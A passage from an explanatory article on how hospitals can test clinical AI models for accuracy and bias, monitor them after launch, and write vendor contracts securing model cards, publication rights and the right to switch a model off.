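A hospital with ten delirium cases can't tell whether the model catches half of them or nearly all. Testing for bias is harder still because it requires enough cases in each group. If ten of a larger hospital's 50 patients with delirium are Black, its estimate for Black patients is as uncertain as the one in the first row. Several small hospitals could pool their results if they used the same model version and threshold and their contracts allowed it.

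Testing a model before launch isn't enough. When Google's breast-screening model was used in London, its threshold had to change after about two weeks. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. It cites WISeR, Medicare's programme for reviewing care in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Only because both decisions were recorded is it known that, out of every 100 requests, clinicians approved 22 of the 38 that the software hadn't.

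### Terms to put in a contract

Nonalgorithmic recommends that once the federal cards disappear, hospitals require the same information in their purchase agreements and ask for a new card with each update. This takes little work if the vendor already has a card, and a hospital can enforce a written claim about accuracy.

| Contract term | Conflict it addresses | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A full model card with every update | The vendor gains by leaving out weak results | Staff time for the vendor, and for the hospital to check it |
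| The right to test the model and publish the results | The vendor gains if only good results appear | Testing, and perhaps a higher price |
| The right to switch the model off without a penalty | The vendor earns more the longer the model runs | A higher price or a shorter contract |
| A list of the vendor's payments and grants to the hospital and its staff | The buyer's judges may gain from the sale | A little administration |

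The right to publish matters because some software contracts have contained gag clauses, which forbid customers to discuss a product's faults. Since 2020, a federal rule has largely barred developers of certified health software from restricting what customers say about its usability, security and users' experiences. HTI-5 seems to leave this ban unchanged, since the contents of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) list no changes to it. But the ban doesn't cover a company that sells AI without certified software. A hospital should refuse any clause that requires such a vendor's approval to publish a study. The vendor can reasonably ask to see the paper first, to correct mistakes and protect trade secrets, as long as it has a short deadline and no veto.

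Hospitals have their own reasons not to publish results. A manager who spent $2 million on a model may not want colleagues at other hospitals to read that it failed. Before launch, the committee could agree to publish the main results whatever they are, and name someone outside the purchasing department to write the report.

Clinicians who have the right to switch a model off also need a rule for when to do so. A hospital might agree to pause a sepsis model if fewer than one in ten of its alerts is correct for two months in a row, or if it causes nurses to miss more urgent calls. A senior clinician should be able to pause it immediately without asking the executive whose budget depends on it. Pausing is also risky because staff may have come to rely on the alerts, so the ward needs a plan for working without them.

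Large health systems can insist on such terms because vendors want their business. A hospital with 40 beds probably can't, but it could negotiate through a group purchasing organisation, which buys drugs and supplies for many hospitals at once. These organisations have the bargaining power to demand model cards and publication rights. However, they typically earn fees from the vendors whose products their members buy, so hospitals would need to know what those fees are before trusting the organisation's advice.
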